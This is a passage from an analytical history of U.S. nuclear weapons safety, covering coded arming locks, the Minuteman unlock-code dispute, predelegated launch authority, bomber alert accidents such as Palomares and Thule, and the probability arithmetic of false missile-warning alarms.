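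The defense of the W88 is fairly strong, because the Navy's missiles spent most of their time at sea, the fix would have cost billions, and losing range mattered more while the Soviet Union was hunting American submarines. The Navy's practice of loading missiles with the warheads attached is harder to defend, as is its refusal to trade less than 4 percent of the missile's range for a propellant that would not detonate.

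The defense is weaker for the SRAM-A. "Much less than one in 100" is not very reassuring when an accident could contaminate about 100 square kilometers, the area that Drell and colleagues gave for the detonation of a typical warhead's explosive. A shortage of money also does not explain why the missile stayed on the runway, since taking it off alert required no new hardware. The bombers could stay on alert with other weapons, as they did after June 1990. Strategic Air Command would have lost some ability to get through Soviet air defenses, which mattered in the 1970s and 1980s. But Fowler had asked the government to weigh that loss against the danger in 1974, and the Secretary of Defense did not hear the case in person until 1989.

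The critics got much of what they wanted, partly because the Cold War ended. In 1994, in testimony quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons said the stockpile was becoming safer and more reliable "simply because we are retiring older weapons". If the Soviet Union had survived, many of those weapons might have stayed in service for years while the government waited for their replacements.

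## Locks, launch codes and the fear of being unable to fire

Fowler and Peurifoy worried that a fire or crash might set off a weapon by accident. A permissive action link, or PAL, guards instead against someone who has an intact weapon and wants to use it without orders. It is a switch inside the weapon that interrupts the arming circuits until someone enters the right code. It offers little protection in a fire or crash, for which designers rely on strong links and weak links.

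Even against people, the lock's protection is limited, because it opens for anyone who enters the right code, authorized or not. A commentary in War on the Rocks notes that American safeguards focus on preventing use before the president has authorized any. It argues that unauthorized launch is a greater danger after a first limited strike, when some crews would already have their codes.

The lock's location also matters. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, distinguishes a PAL, which is part of the weapon, from a "use control system", which governs the missile or other launch vehicle. A thief could bypass the launcher's lock by removing the warhead from its missile, but the PAL would still be in the warhead.

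### American bombs on allied aircraft

By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with the forces of its NATO allies, though American soldiers formally kept custody of them. Late that year, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program for Congress, toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a scientist from Los Alamos. At one airfield Agnew saw West German fighter-bombers loaded with American bombs and guarded by a young American soldier. According to Burr, Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out and started to take off without permission. The soldier was unsure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

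The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, later called the arrangement "just a token custody", according to a hearing transcript released by the National Security Archive. He feared spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and a "Colonel's Revolt", his term for rebellious officers seizing the weapons. One base depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

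Agnew proposed a coded switch and, according to Schlosser, demonstrated an early version to the committee in Washington. Two American custodians would connect a decoder to the weapon by cable, and each would enter his half of a four-digit code. The switch would then take between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock. While it was locked, an ally could have the bomb on its aircraft without being able to use it.

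President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way, the National Security Archive reports. Until then, control depended largely on orders. Commanders of nuclear-armed units had instructions not to fire without specific authority from the American commander in Europe, according to a briefing reprinted by OpEdNews.

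### What the locks could do

In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed the options in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four possible aims for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

- stopping a single "psychotic" individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
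- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat
- making a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it

Wiesner thought existing safeguards met the first aim at least in part. The available equipment could not fully achieve the last aim, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

The equipment would also vary by weapon. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock. Bombs that could not easily take one would have a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Crews would keep the arming plugs for those bombs, for short-range missiles and for one type of artillery shell in safes designed to destroy their contents. Wiesner had no specific solution for the Davy Crockett, a very small missile that troops might carry close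 to the front.

He offered five programs. The cheapest, at about $3 million, covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. The most expensive, at about $23 million, covered all the weapons assigned to NATO, including those held by American forces and those on aircraft carriers in European waters. On June 6, Kennedy chose the most expensive in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160). He also ordered urgent research on better locks. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority the following March.

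Wiesner expected installation to finish by August 1964, but in 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger found that many short-range weapons still had no PAL. Installing the remaining PALs took about two more years.

### The case against locks

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, had opposed a lock from the start. Schlosser quotes their argument that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". They considered the weapons in Europe "adequately safe, within the limits of the operational requirements imposed on them". The State Department's lawyers disagreed, and the department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961) supported a lock and criticized a paper by the Chiefs on readiness and safety.

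Some of the military's resistance was political. In *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin (2025) writes that senior generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them. But the generals also had serious practical objections.

A lock adds another switch in series, which can jam and cause a dud. Wiesner replied that the equipment was simple and that people now generally agreed it would not reduce the weapons' reliability. This was weak evidence, because the hardware was still in development and the government planned to install it in a hurry.

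A working lock can also prevent a crew from firing if they don't have the code. Someone might lose or garble it, or an attack might cut the communications needed to send it. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Holifield's committee in September 1962 that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous". He feared that American troops would be unable to use their weapons because a nuclear explosion had destroyed a headquarters. "We can be disarmed in effect", he said, by a device that engineers had rushed.

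Lemnitzer feared that if a single headquarters held the codes, an enemy could destroy it first and disable every weapon that depended on it, a more serious failure than a jammed switch, which disables one weapon. In the extreme case, known as decapitation, an attack kills or isolates the national leaders who can release the codes. In 1961 Sandia Corporation, which generally favored coded switches, warned that an enemy might also use the control system itself, perhaps with help from saboteurs, to disable much of the arsenal.

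Even Holifield thought Kennedy had gone too far. His committee wanted locks on weapons that allies might seize, but saw no need for them on American ships, where they might obstruct or delay a launch. Lemnitzer agreed that locks were useful in certain areas, so by then he and Holifield disagreed less about them than the Chiefs' earlier statements suggest.

On communications, Wiesner answered that any headquarters able to send an order to fire could also send a code. If a crew would wait for an order anyway, the lock makes it only slightly more dependent on the radio. The extra risk comes when an order arrives without a usable code, or when a commander has permission to fire without waiting for an order.

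Wiesner added that the government could store the codes at any level of command. In an emergency it could give them to the American custodians in the field. This would restore the readiness they had before the locks, but also most of the old danger, since the custodians could then unlock the weapons themselves. Similarly, storing copies in more places makes it less likely that an attack destroys them all but more likely that someone misuses one.

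Later locks involved similar trade-offs. Some disable the weapon after too many wrong entries, which prevents guessing but also disables it if the crew keeps mistyping a genuine code. Other changes made the locks easier to use in war. One model accepted six different codes, so a single message could unlock a chosen group of weapons and leave the rest locked.

### How a lock could help readiness

The locks also had a military advantage because they let the United States spread its weapons more widely. Weapons in a few well-guarded depots are easier to protect from theft but also easier to destroy in one attack. Moving them to many sites improves their chances of surviving, but puts more of them near allied troops and advancing enemies. If a weapon is lost, its lock can still prevent unauthorized use.

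Bellovin writes that the Pentagon valued locks in West Germany, where it wanted short-range nuclear weapons with units near the eastern border. A Soviet-led invasion might quickly overrun those units, or a desperate junior officer might fire a weapon without permission. Locks reduced both dangers, so the Pentagon could accept positions that would otherwise have been too risky. Sandia Corporation had argued more generally in 1961 that more safety might make more readiness "tenable".

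The Joint Chiefs were therefore right about a single weapon, since a lock cannot make a bomb more likely to explode when a crew commands it. But they were wrong about the force as a whole, because locks can make a government willing to keep more bombs where they would survive and be available. Kennedy's halt to new deployments is good evidence for this, because his administration withheld weapons from the field until it had a plan for locks.

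This shows that a gain for one requirement need not be a loss for the other. But part of the gain in readiness came from lifting the government's own restriction. The rest depended on codes reaching scattered units in wartime, which no war has tested. Weapons near the border were also more exposed to capture, and Wiesner had acknowledged that the first locks could not fully protect a weapon in enemy hands.

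### The Minuteman codes

NSAM 160 did not cover the Minuteman, a land-based intercontinental missile that Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept in silos in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision about locks for the missile until a feasibility study was ready.

Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later said that SAC had kept the missiles' "secret unlock code" at eight zeros. According to IFLScience's report of his account, SAC worried less about an unauthorized launch than about anything that might slow an authorized one. The story spread widely, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true.

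The Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM", meaning a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Commonplace Facts (2020) quotes more of the reply, which describes the procedure in the present tense. A crew must first enable, or unlock, the missile. Two separate launch control centers must then command the launch, using codes that the centers do not store.

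Blair (2015) answered with passages from the Air Force's own manuals. In the underground launch control centers, a panel with eight small dials controlled the unlocking step. The 1973 manual gives the normal setting of the dials as 00000000. To unlock the missiles, a crew member turned a switch beside the dials, and the wartime checklist had no step for entering a code. By March 1978 the normal setting had changed, and the checklist now required the crew to enter an unlock code before turning the switch.

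Blair also quoted SAC's official history for 1977. It describes a program called Rivet Save, which removed the unlocking code from the launch control centers. From then on, the code would arrive in the message ordering a launch.

These documents establish the most important part of Blair's claim, that before the change a crew needed no outside code to unlock its missiles, so this step could not stop a crew from acting without orders. The Air Force's description of current procedure does not contradict that, because it does not cover the system before 1977.

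The documents are less clear about whether eight zeros was the code. The 1973 manual states that turning the switch made a "secure code" available to another panel, and SAC's history refers to a code kept in the center. The zeros may have been only the resting position of the dials, with the real code stored elsewhere in the equipment. The Air Force's sentence could then be literally true, but it would still mislead anyone who took it to mean that crews had always needed a code from outside. It could also be true simply because nobody ever unlocked a Minuteman to fire it in a war. Blair, who had operated the system, insisted that the missiles would have rejected a launch command unless the dials were set to zeros, but the passages he quoted do not prove this.

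Even if the code was eight zeros, as Blair claimed, the crew still had to turn its launch keys, and other safeguards applied. But he did not think these were enough. He told Burr that two crew members could have composed a valid launch order and had it sent to the entire strategic missile force.

Bellovin credits the change to Blair, who had warned Congress about the problem. SAC's history gives a more mundane reason. SAC wanted to save money by using fewer crews for longer hours, so it decided to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. That weakened the rule that two people must watch each other around nuclear weapons, and the new code made up for it. Blair wrote that officers had been sleeping on duty all along, in which case the code was almost entirely a gain for the never requirement.

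### Permission in advance

The fear of decapitation predated locks, but locks made it more pressing. In 1950 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded SAC, argued that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. President Eisenhower responded by predelegating authority to use nuclear weapons. He began in the mid-1950s with weapons for defending American airspace, approved a broader authorization in May 1957 and issued detailed instructions to commanders at the end of 1959.

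*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes who held this authority and when it applied. The commanders included the heads of SAC and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could act if an attack threatened the United States or major American forces and there was no time, or no way, to reach the president. The permission lasted only until they could contact him or his successor. An attack on forces overseas did not have to be nuclear, so a conventional invasion of West Germany might have qualified.

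The limits varied with the danger of escalation. Bundy's 1964 memorandum, released by the National Security Archive, summarizes them. Senior commanders could act without consulting the president only against threatening military targets, such as incoming bombers, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas. In other cases, a commander had to make every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" to reach the president. If the Soviet Union attacked only American forces abroad, commanders could strike the attackers but not Soviet territory. If it attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president, the head of SAC had instructions to strike the Soviet Union.

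Eisenhower was uneasy about this. He rewrote parts of the instructions himself, said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and wanted only six or seven officers to read them. He also asked the Pentagon to brief each commander so that all would understand the instructions the same way.

He had reason to worry. Feaver and Geers report that LeMay told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet aircraft on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. The limits in Bundy's summary would not have let a commander do that on his own authority.

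Feaver and Geers nonetheless think that predelegation compares well with the alternatives. The legal line of succession runs through the vice president, congressional leaders and the cabinet, many of whom might die in the same attack or know little about the war plans. Passing command automatically down a military chain instead might be unconstitutional, and it could produce several "presidents" at once as communications failed and recovered. Predelegation keeps the legal authority with the president, who can make the conditions as narrow as he likes. The case is strongest for defensive weapons, which are useful only if fired within minutes and would mostly explode in American and Canadian airspace.

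Secrecy made it harder to judge whether the conditions were narrow enough. Revealing some of them would have helped deterrence, but too much detail might have helped an enemy defeat the system. During the 1964 election campaign, President Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority, although he had renewed it in March. Bundy advised him to issue a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

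By 1968 the plans called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of them and answering a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. In 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the authority. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources in 1998 who said some elements remained. The current position is not public.

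A commander cannot use advance permission to fire if he lacks the codes. A government can therefore combine locks with predelegation by giving the codes to a few senior commanders, who could still fire if Washington were destroyed, and keeping them from pilots and missile crews. The never requirement then depends on those few commanders rather than on the thousands of people who could fire on their own without locks.

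### Why submarines went without

American missile submarines had no such lock until 1997. An ally or an invading army was unlikely to seize a submarine at sea, and radio contact with a submerged submarine is difficult. The fear of being unable to fire for lack of a code was also especially strong, because the submarines' job was to guarantee retaliation.

The Navy's main argument was that a launch already required many people. Mel Lyman, a retired captain, describes the old procedure in the Naval Submarine League's *Crimson Tide*, named after a film about a mutiny over a launch order. The crew checked the order against a sealed code that two people controlled together. The captain then announced an order to release nuclear weapons over the loudspeakers, and his second in command made a similar announcement over a separate telephone system. The weapons crew had to hear both before it could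 comply. Lyman writes that submariners successfully argued for years that a lock would be redundant.

The argument is reasonable, but the number of people involved makes the protection look stronger than it was. Most of the crew never saw the order and relied on the same two officers' word that it was genuine. If both were mistaken or dishonest, the others had little basis for objecting.

After the Cold War, a commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, reviewed the safeguards on all American nuclear weapons. It recommended locking a critical part of each submarine's launch system in a safe that the crew could not open. The Navy chose to lock up the captain's launch key. Since October 1, 1997, the crew has needed information from the launch message to work out the safe's combination. The missiles and warheads have no lock, so Lyman classes the safe as use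 control, not a PAL.

The Navy insisted that the change not delay a launch, lengthen the message or make the missiles less reliable. The crew therefore works out the combination while carrying out other launch steps. The safe has two locks with the same combination, and either one will open it, so the captain can still get his key if one lock jams. The combination is set on shore by a team split into two groups, each of which knows only half.

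According to Lyman, the commission rejected the idea that a rogue crew was a real danger. It accepted some loss of readiness because the Soviet threat had receded. It also thought the safe would help the captain by providing two independent signs that an order was genuine, the sealed code and a combination that opened the safe. Separate organizations create and distribute the code and the combination. A captain with less reason to doubt a genuine order may carry it out more readily, so the safe could also help meet the always requirement.

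Lyman, who managed a weapons safety program, reported that exercises and test launches in the first year went as designed. But only the top levels of command hold both the sealed code and the combination. A peacetime test cannot show whether anyone at those levels would survive an attack and be able to reach a submarine.

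## Accidents with weapons kept on alert

Unlike missile submarines, which could hide, SAC's bombers were vulnerable to a surprise attack because Soviet planners could easily locate their airfields. In the mid-1950s, the Soviet Union was building hydrogen bombs, long-range bombers and intercontinental missiles. SAC's commanders feared losing their whole force on the ground, so they put part of it on alert. Crews lived near bombers loaded with nuclear weapons and could take off within 15 minutes.

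An official history by Strategic Air Command (1991) dates the start of ground alert to October 1, 1957. SAC had 11 percent of its bombers and tankers on alert that year and reached its goal of one-third in 1960. President Kennedy then raised the goal to one-half, which SAC met in July 1961. U.S. Air Force planners set aside about $25 million in one year's construction budget for the new buildings that ground alert needed.

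### Bombers in the air

General Thomas Power, who took over SAC in 1957, also wanted some armed bombers always in the air, where they would survive even if an attack destroyed every base. Burr (2010) adds two other motives. Power thought he could expand the flights in a crisis to strengthen the American diplomatic position, and bombers already in the air would have a head start if the United States struck first.

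SAC ran the first test, called Head Start, from a base in Maine in late 1958. It was the first exercise to use the new sealed-pit weapons. John McCone, of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to confine the test to one base, so that a crash on takeoff or landing could scatter radioactive material only there. One B-52 had caught fire at the base in June, and another crashed nearby in September. President Eisenhower did not let the bombers carry nuclear weapons until mid-October, a month into the test.

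By 1961 the flights were routine, and SAC soon called them Chrome Dome. About a dozen B-52s were always in the air on 24-hour missions. Time's *SAC's Deadly Daily Dozen* put the cost of fuel and spare parts at $65 million a year. Power wanted a quarter of his planes in the air, which would have cost $750 million.

The bombers turned back at a set point unless they received a coded order to attack. This rule kept a missed message from causing an attack, but it could not stop a crew from attacking without orders. Burr cites a former B-52 pilot, Don Clawson, who wrote that no electronic lock prevented a crew from arming and dropping its bombs.

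### Counting the exposure

The expected number of crashes with nuclear weapons aboard is the crash rate per flying hour multiplied by the hours flown with weapons. Strategic Air Command's history allows a rough estimate of those hours because it lists the number of B-52s on airborne alert on the last day of each year. From 1961 to 1967, the counts were 10, 12, 11, 9, 12, 3 and 4. If those days were typical, the bombers flew about 534,000 hours on armed alert over the seven years.

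Four B-52s crashed on these missions between January 1961 and January 1968, or about one for every 134,000 hours flown. The first crashed at Goldsboro, and the second less than two months later in California, after a loss of cabin pressure forced the crew to fly low and burn too much fuel. The others crashed at Palomares and Thule. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011) counts a fifth, which broke up in a storm over Maryland in 1964 with two bombs aboard, but that bomber was flying home to its base.

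The same crash rate gives very different results depending on how many bombers are in the air:

| Bombers always in the air | Armed flying hours per year | Expected crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35,000 | 0.26, or one every four years |
| 12 | 105,000 | 0.8, or one every 15 months |
| 138, roughly what Power's $750 million would have bought | 1.2 million | 9 |

Because this estimate is based on only four crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two and a half times as high. Even at the lowest plausible rate, Power's plan would have caused about two crashes a year.

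Short periods without a crash are also weak evidence of safety. During the Cuban missile crisis, SAC flew up to 75 armed missions a day for about a month, and Kennedy later gave Power a plaque for the command's perfect flight safety record. At the average crash rate, SAC had about a two-in-three chance of getting through that month without a crash.

There were two crashes during alert operations in 1961 and a fire on the ground in 1964. The command's history omits all three and wrongly states that alert operations ran "without incident" until January 1966.

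A crash does not always release radioactive material, so the full risk is the number of hours flown with weapons aboard, times the crash rate, times the chance that a crash sets off or burns a weapon. Engineers at Sandia could reduce only the last of these. SAC and the Pentagon decided how many hours were flown with weapons aboard.

### Bunker Hill, December 1964

Bombers on ground alert spent few hours in the air, but their crews still had to practice getting them to the runway quickly. On December 8, 1964, B-58 bombers were taxiing during one of these exercises at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana. According to the Department of Defense's summary, the jet blast from the aircraft ahead helped push one B-58 off an icy taxiway. Its landing gear hit a concrete box and the aircraft caught fire. The navigator ejected but died.

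The bomber carried five nuclear weapons, and parts of them burned. Wolfgang writes that the contamination stayed close to the aircraft and that crews removed it. He says the accident, which involved an unforeseen mix of cold and heat, showed that designers needed a systematic approach to safety.

A similar accident had happened in 1958, when a bomber's landing gear collapsed as it taxied at an overseas base and the resulting fire destroyed its bomb. The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967) records that the runway was contaminated and that bomb-disposal staff carried radioactive particles away on their shoes. SAC kept its loaded bombers on ground alert after both accidents.

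### Palomares, January 1966

On January 17, 1966, a B-52 on airborne alert met a tanker near the coast of Spain for its third refueling. The bomber approached slightly too fast, and the tanker's refueling boom struck its frame. The bomber's left wing broke off and both aircraft crashed, killing seven of the 11 men aboard.

Three of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs fell near the village of Palomares, and the conventional explosive in two of them went off on impact and scattered plutonium. More than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the cleanup, which sent about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States. The fourth fell into the sea. More than 30 Navy ships searched for it, and one raised it after 80 days.

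Strategic Air Command's (SAC's) history describes the bomber's flight as a "training mission". In 1961, Washington had let SAC announce the flights but insisted on the label "airborne indoctrination training".

Refueling in midair was a known danger. The Defense Atomic Support Agency lists a collision between a tanker and a B-52 carrying two bombs. The bombs ended up about 20 feet from where the bomber hit the ground. A bomber that stayed up for 24 hours had to refuel several times, so crews on airborne alert repeated one of the riskier parts of flying every day.

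Strategic Air Command (SAC) cut the number of bombers in the air to about four, probably after the accident. Air & Space Forces Magazine places the cut before it, but SAC's figures show 12 bombers aloft on December 31, 1965, and three a year later.

### Thule, January 1968

Thule Air Base in Greenland had a radar that would give early warning of a Soviet missile attack. On January 21, 1968, a B-52 was flying an alert mission nearby when extra seat cushions, placed too close to a heat source, caught fire. The crew used up every extinguisher and bailed out when smoke filled the cabin. Six of the seven survived.

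The aircraft hit the sea ice about seven miles from the base, and all four bombs broke apart. They held more than 13 pounds of plutonium. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that about half of it spilled onto the ice and that most of the rest stayed in the wreckage. About 700 people worked on the cleanup in temperatures averaging 25 degrees below zero Fahrenheit and removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water. Strategic Air Command's history claims that the workers removed "all possible traces" of radioactive material. According to Wolfgang, an unknown amount escaped, although later samples from the area were normal.

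Sagan pointed out in *The Limits of Safety* that the flight was itself a safety measure. SAC kept a bomber near Thule so that, if the base went silent, the crew could report whether the radar was still there. If the burning aircraft had hit the base, the accident could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

The crash also caused a political crisis, because Denmark, which governed Greenland, did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory. Burr writes that American officials had never asked permission to fly them there and had relied instead on a 1951 defense agreement and a private understanding with a Danish prime minister. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes four months of negotiations that led to a new agreement. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025), the secret terms kept Greenland free of nuclear weapons in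 peacetime but allowed them in a defense emergency.

### The end of airborne alert

The Pentagon ended the flights the day after the Thule crash, but officials had been arguing about them for years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SAC Airborne Alert Indoctrination Program* (1965) includes a memorandum about them that the chairman sent to Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara a month before the Palomares accident. Histories of the program generally report that McNamara tried to cancel the flights in 1966, that SAC and the Joint Chiefs objected, and that the two sides compromised on four aircraft.

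*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* proposed cutting the share of bombers on alert from 53 percent to 43 percent, against the advice of the Joint Chiefs. McNamara argued that American missiles would almost certainly deter a surprise attack in normal times, and that war was more likely to grow out of a crisis, which would give Strategic Air Command time to put more bombers on alert. He expected this and a related cut in the number of crews to save about $1 billion over five years. The memorandum does not discuss airborne alert, but the argument applies even more strongly to a few bombers kept in the air at great expense.

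The growth of the missile force supports McNamara's argument. At the end of 1961, SAC had 10 bombers in the air and only 26 intercontinental missiles on alert, so the bombers were a substantial part of the force that might survive an attack. Six years later, it had four bombers in the air and 955 missiles on alert, most of them in hardened silos. The Navy had hundreds more on submarines. Airborne alert had once been important for meeting the always requirement, but by 1968 it added very little.

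According to Strategic Air Command's history, the two accidents alone would not have ended the program, and rising costs and the new missiles also contributed. This is plausible, since the flights continued for two years after Palomares. The missiles made the flights easy to give up, and the Thule crash probably determined when they ended.

Grounding the bombers took one day, required no new hardware, and removed a risk that the weapons' designers had not yet eliminated. ENDS was still about a decade from entering service, as was insensitive explosive, which might have prevented the contamination at Palomares. Donnell lists the grounding first among the Pentagon's responses to the two accidents and says it was meant to reduce "weapon exposure".

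SAC still wanted to be able to resume the flights. Unredacted's *Declassification at the Pentagon II* (2020) describes SAC's plans for raising both air and ground alert in an emergency. President Nixon used them in October 1969, when he secretly sent nuclear-armed B-52s over northern Alaska for several days, hoping to get Soviet help in the Vietnam negotiations. These flights exposed weapons to the same hazards as the earlier flights, but for days instead of all year.

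### Damascus, September 1980

Missiles had made airborne alert unnecessary, but some of them were dangerous to keep ready. The Titan II was kept in its silo with its liquid propellants loaded so that it could launch almost at once. Crews did maintenance beside the fueled missile, whose fuel and oxidizer would ignite on contact with each other.

On the evening of September 18, 1980, an Air Force repairman dropped a heavy wrench socket in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas. As Weaver recounts, the socket fell about 70 feet, bounced and struck the missile, and fuel began to leak from a pressurized tank. Eight and a half hours later, early on September 19, the vapor exploded, killing one person and seriously injuring others. The warhead stayed intact and released no radioactive material.

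Keeping the missile with empty tanks would have been safer, because a dropped tool could not then have caused a fuel leak. But crews would have needed time to fill the tanks before launching, and an attack might have destroyed the missile first. The Minuteman eased this conflict between safety and readiness, because its solid fuel cannot leak and it could launch at least as quickly as the Titan II. SAC had 56 Titan IIs at the end of 1980 and had retired them all by the end of 1987.

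Solid-fuel missiles still carried some hazards. In 2008, a fire at a Minuteman silo in Wyoming burned through cables leading to the missile. Nobody noticed until maintenance workers found the burned cables five days later. The warhead was undamaged.

### Taking bombers off alert, and proposals to put them back

Bombers stayed on ground alert for 23 years after Thule, although their numbers fell. For much of that time, some carried the SRAM-A, the missile that Peurifoy had tried to get off the runways. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with little or no warning was no longer a realistic threat and ordered all the bombers off alert. The next day crews began unloading about 40 aircraft.

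The loss of readiness was limited, because SAC could return the bombers to alert within 24 hours and 500 land-based missiles remained ready to launch. Removing the weapons from the aircraft ended the danger of an engine fire or runway collision involving a loaded bomber.

The idea of restoring bomber alert has come up several times since. Trevithick (2017), in *No, the USAF Hasn't Put its Nuclear Bombers Back on 24/7 Alert*, thought merely considering it might have some benefit, but restoring the alert would be costly and could lead to accidents and provocations. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress recommended planning to keep part of the future bomber fleet on continuous alert.

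Supporters can point out that the United States now keeps its nuclear bombers at only a few bases, so a surprise attack could destroy most of them. The bombs and cruise missiles now in service are also much safer than the bombs at Palomares because they have both ENDS and insensitive explosive. A runway accident would therefore be less likely to scatter plutonium than in the 1960s.

However, McNamara's argument still applies. Submarines and land-based missiles can retaliate even if every bomber is lost, and a crisis would probably give the Air Force time to load its aircraft. Continuous alert would help mainly in an attack without warning, but it would create a risk of accidents every day. The government could also help more bombers survive by spreading them, unloaded, over more airfields, which would not expose any weapons to accidents.

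## Launch on warning and false alarms

A submarine can hide from an attack, and a bomber can take off on a warning and turn back if the warning proves false. A missile in a silo sits at a location the enemy knows, and nobody can recall it after launch. A president may therefore lose the silo missiles by waiting for proof of an attack, but launching them on a warning alone may start a war by mistake.

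In 1970 Paul Nitze, a member of the American arms control delegation, feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy American missile silos. He thought the United States could acquire the ability to strike first, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and "move entirely to sea". Launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, he thought, but Washington might be forced into it (declassified records in National Security Archive, 2019). By October 1979 the American war plan included an option to launch the Minuteman missiles before the first enemy warhead landed. The military called this "launch under attack", but the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined that term and "launch on warning" identically.

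### From a sensor report to a launch order

A missile fired from the Soviet Union needed about 30 minutes to reach an American silo. Satellites introduced in the early 1970s could detect the heat of its motor soon after launch, giving nearly 30 minutes of warning. The older radars could detect the missile only after it rose above the horizon, giving about 15 minutes. RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision to launch.

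These figures give a rough timetable, if duty crews need about seven minutes to check the first report and reach the president:

| Minutes after enemy launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The attacking missiles leave their silos |
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the motors |
| 8 | The president learns of the warning |
| 15 | Radars detect the attack |
| 23 | Last moment to order a launch |
| 30 | The first warheads reach American silos |

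The president has 15 minutes to hear the evidence, consult advisers and choose a response. If he waits for the radars to confirm the satellite report, he has eight minutes at most.

For the last step, analysts at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas thought that launch crews needed 11 minutes to receive, check and carry out an order. Blair, who had served on a launch crew in the early 1970s, said they needed three at most.

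An attack from submarines near the American coast would leave far less time. *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014) cites President Reagan's memoirs, which give a flight time of six minutes. A 1981 Pentagon study considered an attack in which missiles hit the command system three and a half minutes after the first one left the water. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time. Launch on warning was therefore least likely to work against this kind of attack, which also gave the president the strongest reason to hurry.

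Newer weapons may shorten the timetable further. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that gliders, which steer around sensors at very high speed, could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Satellites can still see the rocket that launches a glider, so much of the lost time would be time for radar to confirm the attack.

### Why most alarms are false

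Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks but gives one false alarm every thousand days. Over a million days, it would give an average of about 1,000 false alarms and one real warning. When the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is only about 0.1 percent, even though the sensor misses only 1 percent of attacks.

The false-alarm rate in this example is not especially high. In 1969 a White House analyst, Lawrence Lynn, said that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. He expected the new warning satellite to give about one false alarm a year.

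A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. With the same illustrative figures, the results depend on how many sensors must agree:

| Rule for sounding the alarm | Attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99% | 1 in 1,000 days | 0.1% |
| Either of two sensors | 99.99% | 2 in 1,000 days | 0.05% |
| Both of two sensors | 98% | 1 in a million days | 50% |
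| All three of three sensors | 97% | 1 in a billion days | 99.9% |

Requiring both sensors to agree raises the share of attacks missed from 1 percent to 2 percent. This is the same trade-off as with two switches in series, but the second sensor also adds delay. If it is a radar, the president must wait until minute 15 to learn what it shows.

Whether simultaneous alarms from two very different warning systems mean an attack depends on how likely an attack is compared with matching false alarms. The McDonnell Douglas analysts called the probability of matching false alarms "infinitesimal", but the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is also tiny. If even one false alarm in a hundred had a cause that affected both sensors, the chance that a double alarm meant an attack would fall from 50 percent to about 8 percent.

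The answer also depends on how likely leaders thought an attack was before the alarm. In a crisis, they might put the chance of an attack that day at one in a thousand. The probability of a real attack would then be about 50 percent after a single alarm and 99.9 percent after a double alarm. If they had overestimated the chance of an attack, they would also be too confident that the alarm was real. Crises therefore make a false alarm more dangerous even when the sensors work as well as before.

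### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

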